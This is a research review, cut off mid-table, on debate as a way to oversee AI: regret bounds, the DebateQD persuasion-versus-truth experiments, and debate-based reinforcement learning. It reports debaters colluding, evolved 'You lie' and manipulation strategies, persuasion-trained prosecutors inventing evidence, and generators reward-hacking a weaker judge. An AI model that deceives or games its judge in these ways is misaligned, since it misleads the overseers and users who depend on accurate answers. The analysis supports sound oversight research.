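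A Responder that always contradicts the Proposer wins every round in which the Proposer can be refuted, so its regret is zero. The Proposer now loses with every combination except the safe one, which it finds after an average of 1.5 losses. It therefore gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however many rounds follow. It also loses when it gives the right answer with the indecisive argument, so it has to find the argument that supports its answer.

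This result favours competition, as long as the opponent contests the answers. A persuasion reward would encourage that here, because it depends on the rounds a model wins and not on its worst case. In this game, contradicting the Proposer never does worse than agreeing and sometimes wins. If a trainer instead rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted the proposed answer, the agreeable Responder would help both earn the reward, and the wrong answer could persist indefinitely. This is the collusion that Irving and colleagues feared, and a shared truth reward can't prevent it unless the trainer has the correct answers.

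### A game in which partners do better

Lechner and colleagues then construct a game in which opponents who minimise regret can still fail. It has one special question, *e*, whose answer may be 0 or 1. Whenever *e* comes up, the judge ignores the arguments and gives the correct answer. The game also has infinitely many ordinary questions, and the debaters know that the answer to each is 0. For each ordinary question, one of the Proposer's two arguments secures the verdict 0. If the Proposer uses the other, the Responder can get the verdict 1 by arguing for it. Which argument works varies unpredictably between questions.

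Partners whose only goal is to give correct answers can do this easily. They answer 0 to every ordinary question, guess the first time *e* comes up, and repeat the judge's verdict after that, so they give at most one wrong answer.

For opponents, the proof starts with the Proposer's worst case, in which every question is ordinary and new. The Proposer has to guess which argument works, so it loses half of the rounds on average, even if all its answers are correct. No strategy can therefore guarantee an expected regret below *T*/2. A careless Proposer that ignores earlier verdicts and guesses at random whenever *e* comes up also loses half of those rounds on average. Its expected regret is still at most *T*/2, so it is optimal by the standard of worst-case regret. If *e* comes up in every round, it gives *T*/2 wrong answers on average, or 50 in 100 rounds.

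But a Proposer that remembers the verdict on *e* also has a worst-case regret of *T*/2. Against the same Responder, it would give at most one wrong answer, as the partners do. The opponent doesn't prevent the careless Proposer from learning, since nothing the Responder says affects the verdict on *e*. The careless Proposer also loses a round each time it gets *e* wrong, so a persuasion reward would push it to remember. Lechner and colleagues' proof supports the conclusion that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, because unavoidable losses on some questions can hide avoidable mistakes on others. That is weaker than their description of the example as one in which learning is impossible for adversarial debaters.

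Partners do have one advantage, because both can use their arguments to test the judge. In another of the paper's games, the debaters face a single question and have, say, 20 possible arguments. Either 0 is correct and the judge always answers 0, or 1 is correct and the judge answers 1 whenever either debater uses one particular argument. Partners can try two new arguments per round, so they know the answer after ten rounds. If they alternate between proposing 1 and 0 until then, they give five wrong answers.

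The paper doesn't analyse opponents in this game, but they would still find the answer, probably in almost twice as many rounds. The debater that wants the verdict 0 has no reason to try a new argument, because it might make the judge answer 1. It can safely repeat an argument that has already failed to do so.

### How many mistakes partners must expect

Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension*, which measures how hard a given list of possible judges is to learn from. It is based on a game in which an adversary picks the questions and verdicts to cause the partners as many mistakes as possible. Each verdict must fit at least one judge on the list, and it eliminates the judges that would have decided differently. When the game ends, the score is the largest number of the partners' answers that would have been wrong if one of the remaining judges were the real one. The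 dimension is the highest score the adversary can force when the partners choose their answers and arguments as well as possible.

Unlike learners in ordinary online learning, partners in a debate don't find out after each answer whether it was right, so they have to keep a separate count of past mistakes for every judge that is still possible. The theorem is that partners who don't randomise can limit their mistakes to a finite number if and only if the dimension is finite, and that the lowest possible limit then equals the dimension. The dimension is 1 in the game with the special question and 5 in the game with 20 arguments.

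In this model, the best partners can't do worse than opponents, because they can agree to argue against each other whenever that would be informative. Part of their advantage therefore comes from the model's definitions, which give partners the goal of giving correct answers and opponents the goal of winning. A trainer can't simply assign a neural network the goal of giving correct answers, and needs a reward that produces it. Lechner and colleagues call training with cooperating debaters promising and underexplored, but their theorems don't include such a reward.

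### When the judge makes mistakes

Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge that breaks its rule in *k* verdicts. In the game with 20 arguments, suppose the judge fails to react to the important argument the first ten times a debater uses it. Partners would have to try each argument up to eleven times to be sure. According to the proof, they should expect almost 50 wrong answers in 200 rounds, caused by at most ten wrong verdicts.

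More generally, for any dimension *d*, there are lists of judges for which the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *k* × *d*. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that never does much worse than this. It runs 4*k* copies of the best learner for a reliable judge, proposes the most common answer among them, and lets one randomly chosen copy supply the arguments and learn from the verdict. Most copies never receive a wrong verdict, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 16*kd*. A learner that sees the correct answers directly, with *k* of them falsified, can do better, making about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly, so its error rate approaches the rate of false answers. In debate, the error rate may stay well above the rate of wrong verdicts.

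This can also happen when the errors are random. Suppose the answer is the same for every question and each debater has two arguments, which makes four combinations per question. The judge gives the correct answer after three of them and the wrong one after the fourth, which varies at random. Partners who argue at random and propose the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average. Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong answer, whatever the arguments, in a random third of the rounds. Then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of verdicts are correct, so they carry no information about the answer, and the partners are wrong half of the time, however long they continue. If the judge had announced the answer without a debate and been wrong a third of the time, the majority of verdicts would still have identified it. Debate tolerates fewer random errors because some debates end in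 the wrong verdict even when the judge follows its rule.

Lechner and colleagues prove these results for cooperating debaters, so they aren't evidence against opposition in particular. The minimum number of mistakes also applies to opponents, because partners could have made the same arguments. The limit of 16*kd* does not carry over to opponents, and the paper leaves open how much worse they might do. An unreliable judge is a problem for both partners and opponents.

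### Does competition cause lasting regret?

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, claim more directly that competition prevents efficient learning. In their system, one language model suggests a strategy to several others, which answer without seeing each other's responses. The first model then combines their answers. The language models' weights stay fixed, while small additional networks learn to adjust settings such as the randomness of each model's output. The reward combines scores for doing the task well, agreeing with the final answer and contributing to it. Xie and colleagues argue that total regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T* in this cooperative system and in proportion to *T* in a competitive debate. Ignoring constants, total regret after 10,000 rounds would be 100 in the cooperative system and 10,000 in the debate.

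They define regret as how much less the models earn than they would at equilibrium. In their argument about debate, they assume that the models' rewards always add up to the same amount, that any equilibrium requires the models to randomise, and that the models use no-regret learning. In game theory, a player's regret is usually the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single choice in every round. A no-regret method makes this difference grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

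These assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion in a two-player game. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed how such learning can approximately solve a repeated game. When both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret methods, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a result that *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) describes as well known. The players' total regret divided by the number of rounds equals the sum of the most each could gain by switching from its average strategy while the other kept to its own. If the total regret is 200 after 10,000 rounds, those gains add up to only 0.02 per round.

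In matching pennies, a simple example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability and earn nothing on average. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) examines players who learn this game by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their probabilities in the direction that would have earned more. Their regret grows only in proportion to √*T*, and their average strategies converge to the equilibrium. The game's equilibrium requires randomising, so the game meets the conditions Xie and colleagues set.

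Xie and colleagues' proof goes wrong because it changes what a choice is compared with. The lemma about debate compares each choice with the best reply to what the opponent did in the same round. In matching pennies, a player who has just lost a penny would have won one with the other choice, a difference of two. This happens in half of the rounds, so the average difference is one penny per round, even for perfect players at equilibrium. It never shrinks, only because nobody can foresee a random choice. The proof then inserts this difference into a formula for regret relative to equilibrium. If the rewards always add up to the same amount, then when one model earns less than its equilibrium reward, the others together earn that much more than theirs, so the models' total regret by that definition is exactly zero in every round.

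The conditions also fit debate poorly. A finite zero-sum game where players take turns, see every move and know the judge's rule always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Xie and colleagues' experiments compare their system with multi-agent discussion, which has no winner and no constant-sum reward, so the higher accuracy they report for their system is not evidence for the claim about regret.

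Competing learners can cycle through strategies without settling on one. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that players who use a common family of learning methods in zero-sum games repeatedly return close to their starting point. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) discusses an earlier finding that, under one popular no-regret method, the players' current strategies drift away from an equilibrium that requires randomising, although their average strategies converge to it. This matters for debate training because a developer normally deploys the last version of a model. To obtain the average strategy, the developer would have to keep many versions and choose one at random for each debate.

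### From small games to neural networks

The examples from Lechner and colleagues prove that certain guarantees fail for some judges, but they don't show how common such judges are. The arguments in these examples are symbols without content, and in the game with the special question, knowing which argument works for one ordinary question doesn't help with the next. Neural networks generalise by finding regularities across questions, and these games don't show whether an opponent or a partner would help a network find better ones. The count of wrong answers does measure performance on new questions, since the Proposer answers each one before hearing the verdict, but it doesn't measure transfer to other kinds of task.

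The best learner in their theory also needs a list of judges that includes the real one, and must consider every way the debates could continue. The number of possible arguments alone makes this impossible in practice. To handle so many arguments, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate as a repeated game with fixed rewards and *N* possible statements, where *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if a statement is 1,000 bits long. They assume a program that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even with this program, an efficient method may have regret that grows with √*N*, which is far too large to be useful. If the program adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, the regret after *T* rounds falls to around √(*T* ln *N*). Ignoring constants, that is about 26,000 after a million rounds, or 0.026 per round.

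Training a language model doesn't provide such a program. It makes successful arguments more likely, but the model may never try the best one. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tests language models in repeated games and other sequences of decisions, and finds that their regret often grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But these models were shown the rewards for every option after each round, including the ones they had not chosen, while a debater receives only the verdict on the arguments it made.

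## Do strategies selected to persuade generalise better than strategies selected for truth?

Reedi and colleagues compared competition with a shared reward in language models instead of small games. Their method, DebateQD, evolves debating instructions under one reward or the other. Judge accuracy usually fell less between the training questions and new ones under the competitive reward, and they conclude that competition teaches more transferable reasoning. But the competitive reward never uses the correct answers, so instructions evolved under it can't overfit to them, and this alone could explain most of the difference.

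### Evolving instructions through debate

DebateQD evolves *strategies*, which are instructions added to a debater's prompt. It starts with 35 of them, five in each of seven families. The Rationality family includes "You use logical deduction to win debates", the Authority family includes "You're god", and the Deception family includes "You lie". Three other families cover social proof, likeability and emotional appeal. The last family, Inept Persuasion, is a check on the method. It starts with instructions such as "You use incoherent arguments", and DebateQD keeps its worst members instead of its best.

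In each generation, the strategies compete in a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs strategies of similar rank in each round. With 35 strategies, this takes six rounds. The debates are about QuALITY stories that the judge can't read, and are limited to 150 words per turn and 600 in total. Each pair debates every question four times, so that each strategy defends each answer twice, once speaking first and once speaking second.

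Reedi and colleagues then remove the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model writes replacements in the same style, using the remaining strategies as examples. After 20 generations, this process has produced about 385 strategies, including the original ones. For the 15 highest-rated strategies, they compare the judge's accuracy on the training questions with its accuracy on new questions.

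They ran this experiment with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), which served as debaters, judge and writer of new strategies. For each size, they used training sets of 3, 5, 10 and 100 questions and test sets of the same size, giving twelve conditions. They chose very small sets because overfitting is easier to see in them.

Selection produced better debaters by the tournament's standard. Reedi and colleagues had a model write the same number of strategies from a few examples, without any tournaments. Excluding the inept family, these strategies had an average rating of 412, compared with 544 for the evolved ones.

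### What the two conditions reward

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected result. In the persuasion condition, the expected probability that strategy *i* beats strategy *j* is

*E*_P(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_j − *R*_i)/400)),

where *R*_i and *R*_j are their ratings. Equal ratings give each a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A program adjusts all the ratings until the expected results match the observed win rates as closely as possible.

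In the truth condition, two strategies form a team with a single rating *R*_ij, and each question *q* has a rating *R*_q for its difficulty. The expected probability that the judge answers correctly is

*E*_T(*ij*, *q*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_q − *R*_ij)/400)).

A team therefore plays against the questions, although its members still argue for opposite answers.

A little algebra shows how the two rewards differ. Suppose the judge is right with probability *a* when a strategy defends the correct answer, and with probability *b* when it defends the wrong one. The strategy wins whenever the judge is right in the first case or wrong in the second, so

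win rate = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2, and judge accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2.

If a strategy argues the true and false sides equally often, and wins 80% of its debates on the true side and 60% on the false side, it wins 70% overall and the judge is right in 60% of them. A strategy that wins 70% on the true side and 40% on the false side wins only 55% overall, but the judge is right in 65%. Selection for persuasion therefore favours the first strategy, while selection for truth favours the second. If a strategy's win rate rises by the same amount on both sides, it wins more often but the judge's accuracy doesn't change.

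### The measured gaps

The table gives the average generalisation gap in percentage points. A negative gap means the judge was right more often on the new questions than on the training questions. The last column is the gap for persuasion minus the gap for truth, so a negative number there means the strategies selected to persuade generalised better.

| Model | Questions | Persuasion | Truth | Difference |
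|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | −13.94 |
| 7B | 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −7.44 |
| 7B | 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | −5.83 |
| 7B | 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.59 |
| 32B | 3 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −1.81 |
| 32B | 5 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −1.92 |
| 32B | 10 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −2.41 |
| 32B | 100 | −0.29 | −1.90 | +1.61 |
| 72B | 3 | −7.11 | 2.59 | −9.70 |
| 72B | 5 | −2.27 | −6.00 | +3.73 |
| 72B | 10 | −0.71 | 2.33 | −3.04 |
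| 72B | 100 | −0.41 | 2.77 | −3.18 |

Persuasion has the smaller generalisation gap in ten of the twelve conditions. The abstract's "up to 13.94%" comes from the smallest model with three training and three test questions. Each question in those sets counts for 33 percentage points, so the difference is less than half a question per strategy. With 100 questions, the differences are about −0.6, +1.6 and −3.2 points. The 72B model's result at 100 questions is the best evidence for a lasting effect, because it comes from the largest set and the confidence intervals for the two gaps are far apart.

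If the training and test questions were equally hard, even perfect generalisation would give a gap of about zero. A gap of −7.11 therefore suggests that the three test questions happened to be easier for those debaters than the three training questions. If both conditions used the same questions, subtracting one gap from the other removes any difference in difficulty that affected them equally, which is a reason to compare the signed gaps, as Reedi and colleagues do. But a gap near zero doesn't prove good generalisation, because easier test questions could hide some overfitting.

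The measure used in the persuasion column is also slightly unclear. *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, describes a final round-robin that produced "win rates for persuasion tasks and accuracy scores for truth-seeking tasks". When 15 strategies all play one another, their average win rate is 50% on any set of questions, because every win is another strategy's loss. A gap in average win rate would therefore be zero however badly the strategies generalised. The column probably reports accuracy, because the thesis elsewhere defines the gap as a difference in accuracy, and win rates from a complete round-robin couldn't produce a gap of −7.11. Publishing the underlying scores would settle the question.

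### Accuracy on new questions

The abstract states that selecting for persuasion matched or exceeded selecting for truth on the test questions. The body of the paper claims only that this happened "frequently", and reports that selecting for truth often reached higher accuracy on the training questions. Both the paper and the thesis show accuracy only in charts. The thesis chart for the sets of three questions has an axis marked up to 70%, and guessing would give 50%.

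The gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new questions can shrink because training accuracy is lower, even if accuracy on new questions is no better. If selecting for persuasion and selecting for truth work about equally well on new questions, a developer who has the correct answers has little reason to prefer either. The result would matter more to a developer without the answers, who could select for persuasion and get strategies that are about as good. That would be useful for saving labels if it holds up, but it could be true even if persuasion doesn't teach better reasoning.

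In the 7B run with ten questions, strategies with higher persuasion ratings led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. The algebra above doesn't guarantee this, so the judge must have been getting something useful from the more persuasive debaters. Earlier experiments on persuasive debaters had similar results. However, the correlation covers all seven families, including the inept one, whose incoherent arguments will both lose debates and confuse the judge. A correlation without that family would be more informative about the strategies anyone might want to use.

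### The case that persuasion requires reasons

Reedi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the different behaviour each reward encourages. A model rewarded for truth can do best by just stating the correct answer, so it has no reason to develop an argument and is encouraged to memorise. A model rewarded for persuasion has to give reasons, anticipate objections and adapt its explanation to each new question. They also cite the theory that people developed reasoning largely to produce and evaluate arguments, and suggest that models trained on human writing may have inherited this link between reasoning and argument.

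This explanation fits ordinary question-and-answer training better than it fits DebateQD. DebateQD assigns debaters their sides and uses a judge who has not read the story, so debaters selected for truth can't succeed by just stating the correct answer and must also give reasons.

The strategies are also unlikely to contain memorised details. The model that writes new strategies sees the name of the strategy family and some existing strategies, but no stories, questions, answers or debate transcripts, so it has no story details, such as "the family are missionaries", to write into a strategy. In both conditions, it is also told to write strategies that work for many topics. Truth selection can therefore overfit mainly by keeping strategies that happened to do well on the training questions.

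### Selection without an answer key

Selection can produce a large gap between accuracy on training questions and accuracy on new ones just by keeping lucky strategies. Suppose 35 strategies are equally good, and each leads the judge to the correct answer on a random 60% of questions. On three training questions, about eight will score 100% by chance, and about fifteen will score 67%. The 15 with the highest training accuracy then average about 83%, but on new questions they fall back to 60%, a gap of 23 points. With 100 training questions, luck matters less, and the same calculation gives a gap of between four and five points.

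If the trainer had instead kept the 15 longest strategies, their expected accuracy would be 60% on both sets. Length is unrelated to which answers are correct, so choosing by length can't favour strategies that were lucky with the training answers. The expected gap would be zero even if long strategies were very inaccurate.

Selection for persuasion, like selection by length, doesn't use the correct answers. It can still favour lucky strategies that won on the training questions and would lose on others, but that would be a gap in win rate. Since each strategy defends both answers to every question, a lucky win for the wrong answer lowers the judge's accuracy as much as a lucky win for the correct answer raises it. This reward should therefore produce a small gap in accuracy, whether or not it improves anyone's reasoning.

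The gap need not be exactly zero, because the test questions may be easier or harder, and some strategies may suit the training stories and make debates about them unusually informative. But the table roughly matches what this account predicts. The persuasion gaps stay close to zero, and the truth gaps for the 7B model shrink from 11.67 points with three questions to 0.22 with 100. Lucky selection could also produce the 72B model's remaining gap of 2.77 points, although real strategies tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which leaves less room for luck than in the example.

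*For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) proves a related theorem about systems that first learn to represent images without labels and then fit a simple classifier to the labels. Under certain assumptions about how the system responds to wrong labels, the generalisation gap approaches zero when the classifier is simple compared with the number of training examples. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the part that learned without labels. The theorem doesn't cover debates or prompts, but it relies on the same idea, that a system can overfit labels only through the part of training that uses them.

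Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments also fit this account, because the reward gap was smaller with a model judge than with an answer key, whether or not there was an opponent.

### Overfitting in ordinary prompt selection

Other researchers find similar gaps when they use labels to improve prompts without any debate. In *DLPO* (2025), training accuracy was about 10 percentage points above validation accuracy at the best point of the run, close to the 11.67-point gap in DebateQD's most extreme truth condition. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an average gain across 17 edited prompts of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to the test questions.

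Tuning on very small sets of examples can hurt performance much more. In *BayesPO* (2026), a method that tuned prompts on six examples reduced test accuracy on one task from 81% to 49%, probably because the new prompt included an overly specific length rule that happened to fit those examples. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that a model had revised using 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. These methods changed prompts in response to particular examples, which gives them more ways to overfit than DebateQD's truth condition. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the underlying problem to estimation, since a handful of examples gives an unreliable measure of how good a prompt is.

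In all of these cases, the gap appeared without a cooperative reward. This makes it more likely that the truth condition overfitted because it selected strategies using tiny sets of labelled examples, rather than because it was cooperative.

All of DebateQD's test questions come from one benchmark, so they don't measure transfer. Testing transfer matters for prompts too, since *TextReg* (2026) notes that a prompt may keep working on new questions of the same kind while getting worse on harder variants and related tasks.

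### Other differences between the conditions

The two conditions share the same rules of debate, but they differ in more than the reward:

- Persuasion selection rates single strategies, whereas truth selection rates pairs. A good strategy can drop out because of a poor partner, and a pair that works well together may owe this to the particular training questions.
- A persuasion rating combines results against several opponents and uses the judge's probabilities. A team's rating depends on how often the judge was right, which is a coarse measure when there are three questions. The truth ratings may simply be noisier.
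- The model that writes new strategies receives different instructions. In the persuasion condition, it should make them persuasive, interesting and general. In the truth condition, it should make the team more truth-seeking.
- The persuasion instructions limit each strategy to 200 words, and the truth instructions set no limit. *TextReg* links overfitting to prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions, so a word limit might itself reduce the gap.

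Under the persuasion instructions, the model must also explain why its strategies lead to "the most truthful answer possible", apparently a leftover from the truth version. This might have made the persuasion strategies slightly more honest. Rationality strategies in one persuasion run grew from about 10 words to more than 200, so some exceeded the length limit. Reedi and colleagues don't report the length of the truth strategies.

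The truth condition is also an odd form of cooperation. Both conditions use the same debater prompt, which tells each model to defend its assigned position and doesn't mention a partner. The shared reward gives a model assigned the wrong answer an incentive to argue badly, but the prompt works against this. Two models that could look for the correct answer together and change their minds might generalise quite differently.

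### How certain the differences are

Reedi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each gap. In the headline condition, the interval is −5.28 to 1.19 for persuasion and 3.33 to 18.89 for truth. The two intervals don't overlap in six of the twelve conditions, and persuasion has the lower gap in all six. The thesis reports a statistically significant advantage for persuasion in eight conditions. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that truth has a significant advantage in two others, the 32B model with 100 questions and the 72B model with five.

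These intervals leave out a large source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. Reedi and colleagues computed a gap for each of the 15 selected strategies or teams, then used bootstrap resampling, drawing a new sample from those gaps and recalculating the average 100,000 times. Their description mentions resampling only the strategies or teams.

The published intervals measure how much the result depends on which strategies reached the top 15, but not how much it depends on the questions. Suppose that with every strategy, the judge correctly answers the same two of three training questions and the same one of three test questions. Every strategy then has a gap of 33 points, so resampling the strategies always gives an average of 33 points and an interval with no width. Yet replacing one difficult test question with an easier one could have removed the gap. The 15 strategies also descend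 from a small number of ancestors, so they are not independent samples.

The same problem affects the count of ten out of twelve. If each condition were an independent coin toss, ten or more successes would occur only about 2% of the time. But the researchers chose one question per story, starting with the shortest stories. If they applied this rule consistently, all three model sizes used the same questions, and the three questions in the smallest set also appeared in the larger ones. One unusual question could then influence many of the twelve results. The paper also reports no repeat runs of the evolution on the same questions, which would show how much the outcome varies by chance.

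### What the winning strategies did

In the example run that Reedi and colleagues describe, with the 7B model and 100 questions, the Rationality family led for most of the 20 generations and passed 750 points by generation 16, but the Deception family overtook it in the last two generations. If selection for persuasion mainly rewarded good reasons, the Rationality family should have finished first.

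The surviving Deception strategies are fairly unsophisticated. Most of the later ones tell the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic, cite its achievements and emphasise that experts agree. "You try to manipulate" survived unchanged until at least generation 15. "You lie" and "You invent data", which started with the lowest rating in its family, soon disappeared from the published samples.

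A debater can boast of its expertise just as easily about a story it has never seen as about one from the training set. This strategy would therefore have a small generalisation gap even though it doesn't help anyone understand the text. Some evolved strategies may well have encouraged better arguments, but we can't use a small gap to tell these from tricks that work on the judge whatever the story. Reedi and colleagues also don't describe a quotation check like the one Michael and colleagues used, so their judge had only the opponent's word that a quotation was false.

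More recent evidence comes from training that changes a model's weights. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each received a list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror model that the accused was guilty, with nobody arguing for the defence. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

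This reward favours some tactics that look like reasoning. Across 8,800 arguments from models without this training, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case and the prompt. But misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressuring the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes. These are correlations, and the same model served as both the juror and the auditor that identified the tactics, so its tendencies may have affected both the belief changes and the identification of tactics.

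After 100 training steps with a sceptical juror, the smaller model raised the juror's belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49. On trials it had not trained on, it went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. Both models also invented more claims in two tasks they had never practised, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice. As training progressed, they became worse at recognising the same invented claims as false.

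Wei and colleagues found that rewarding persuasion taught habits that carried over to new cases and even new tasks, but many of these habits were dishonest. Their experiment can't show what would happen with an opponent, who might have exposed the fabrications and kept them from being rewarded. It does undermine the more general argument that persuasion fosters good reasoning because persuading requires giving reasons, since a model can make its reasons up.

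### Controls that would separate the explanations

Reedi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models on one reading benchmark, with a judge that had no training for the role. They warn that using persuasion as the only objective can encourage deception, and propose combining it with a truth reward. According to the thesis, the question sets are also small, each question offers only two answers, biases in the judge could favour certain kinds of argument, and evolving prompts differs from the reinforcement learning that developers use in practice.

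Neither document lists the absence of labels as a rival explanation. Testing it would require separating two things that changed together in DebateQD, whether the debaters compete and whether the reward uses the answer key. Several additional conditions would help:

| Additional condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Select single debaters by how far they convince the judge, with no opponent | Whether a reward without labels has a small gap even without competition |
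| Let debaters compete, but count only the debates in which they defend the correct answer | Whether competition still has a small gap when the reward uses labels |
| Rate single strategies for truth, averaged over many partners, with the same writing instructions as for persuasion | Whether pairs or different instructions caused the gap |
| Keep 15 strategies at random | How much of each gap comes from differences in difficulty between the question sets |
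| Let partners choose and change their answers | Whether the result applies to cooperation without assigned sides |

The condition with no opponent matters most. If its gap is also close to zero, the small gap in DebateQD is no evidence that competition narrows it. If its gap is much larger than the gap with an opponent, Reedi and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible, particularly if accuracy on new questions is also higher with an opponent.

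The researchers already had 100 test questions, so they could easily have improved the test by using all 100 to evaluate the strategies selected on three questions. Resampling those questions along with the strategies, and repeating the evolution several times, would give intervals that reflect the main sources of random variation.

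## Does reinforcement learning through debate produce better answers?

DebateQD changed only the instructions given to debaters. Training a model's weights for persuasion gives it more opportunity both to improve its reasoning and to exploit the judge. The first such experiments measured how often the judge reached the correct verdict after reading a debate. Newer ones test whether the trained model solves problems correctly.

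### The first trained debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalised the other by the same amount, and the trained debaters won more often. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Anthropic was also training the judge on the correct answers, and both figures are averages over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the improvement came mainly from training the judge. For a given version of the judge, the debaters' skill had no strong effect on accuracy.

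Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts on earlier debates. The debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, first learned the format from debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated against itself. At each of its turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. Training then made the debater more likely to produce speeches like the one that led to higher confidence from the judge. This method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of outputs collected in batches and is simpler to run than standard reinforcement learning. The method never used the correct answers.

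Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 test questions. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of their answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

In preliminary tests with one speech per side, samarnesen found that more skilful models led to more accurate verdicts in both debate and the consultancy baselines, which gave no reason to credit competition. In the later experiment, only the debaters' training made the judge more accurate, which suggests that competition helped.

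It is less clear that rebuttals contributed. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants. Reading both consultants' cases together raised this to 75%, and a debate raised it to 77%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, which did not require either side to see the other's case. Verdicts were also equally accurate in debates where each side gave only one speech and could not reply.

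An opponent may have been more useful during training, by making some ways of winning less effective. After self-play, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% less, although the consultant's change was barely significant. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained as a judge, evaluate successive versions of each model. Its assessments of which debaters were stronger had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The debater seems to have learned something that didn't depend on one judge's preferences, although the two judges are related models and may share some biases.

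Since the debater had to defend whichever answer it received, none of this shows that it would answer questions better.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, measured the trained model's own answers. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on a random half of a set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The model played both the generator, which wrote solutions, and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the test problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

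Both players could reason in private before writing what the judge would see. For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it and completed the debate from each. The model could then learn which of several solutions survived criticism best, or which of several critiques of the same solution was most damaging.

In the solo RLAIF baseline, the judge voted on the solution without reading a critique. Only the RLVR run used the answer key for training; the others used it just to measure accuracy.

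In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the generator's first response, so they don't require the critic to be honest. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the best possible case whatever the facts, and care only whether the pressure leads to better solutions.

If the judge accepts more solutions over time, the mathematics may be improving, or the generator may be getting better at persuasion. To tell these apart, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key:

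MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later in training, 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 69 of them and 27 of the incorrect ones. The generator's average reward, which is the share of votes in its favour, rises from 0.72 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20. The share of correct verdicts falls less, from 84% to 72%, because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues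 treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

The solo baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell, and its accuracy rose and then declined. The generator had learned to present wrong solutions in ways the judge would accept. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate training, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

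### A small gain that lasts

The table shows each method's peak accuracy on the test problems.

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo RLAIF | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
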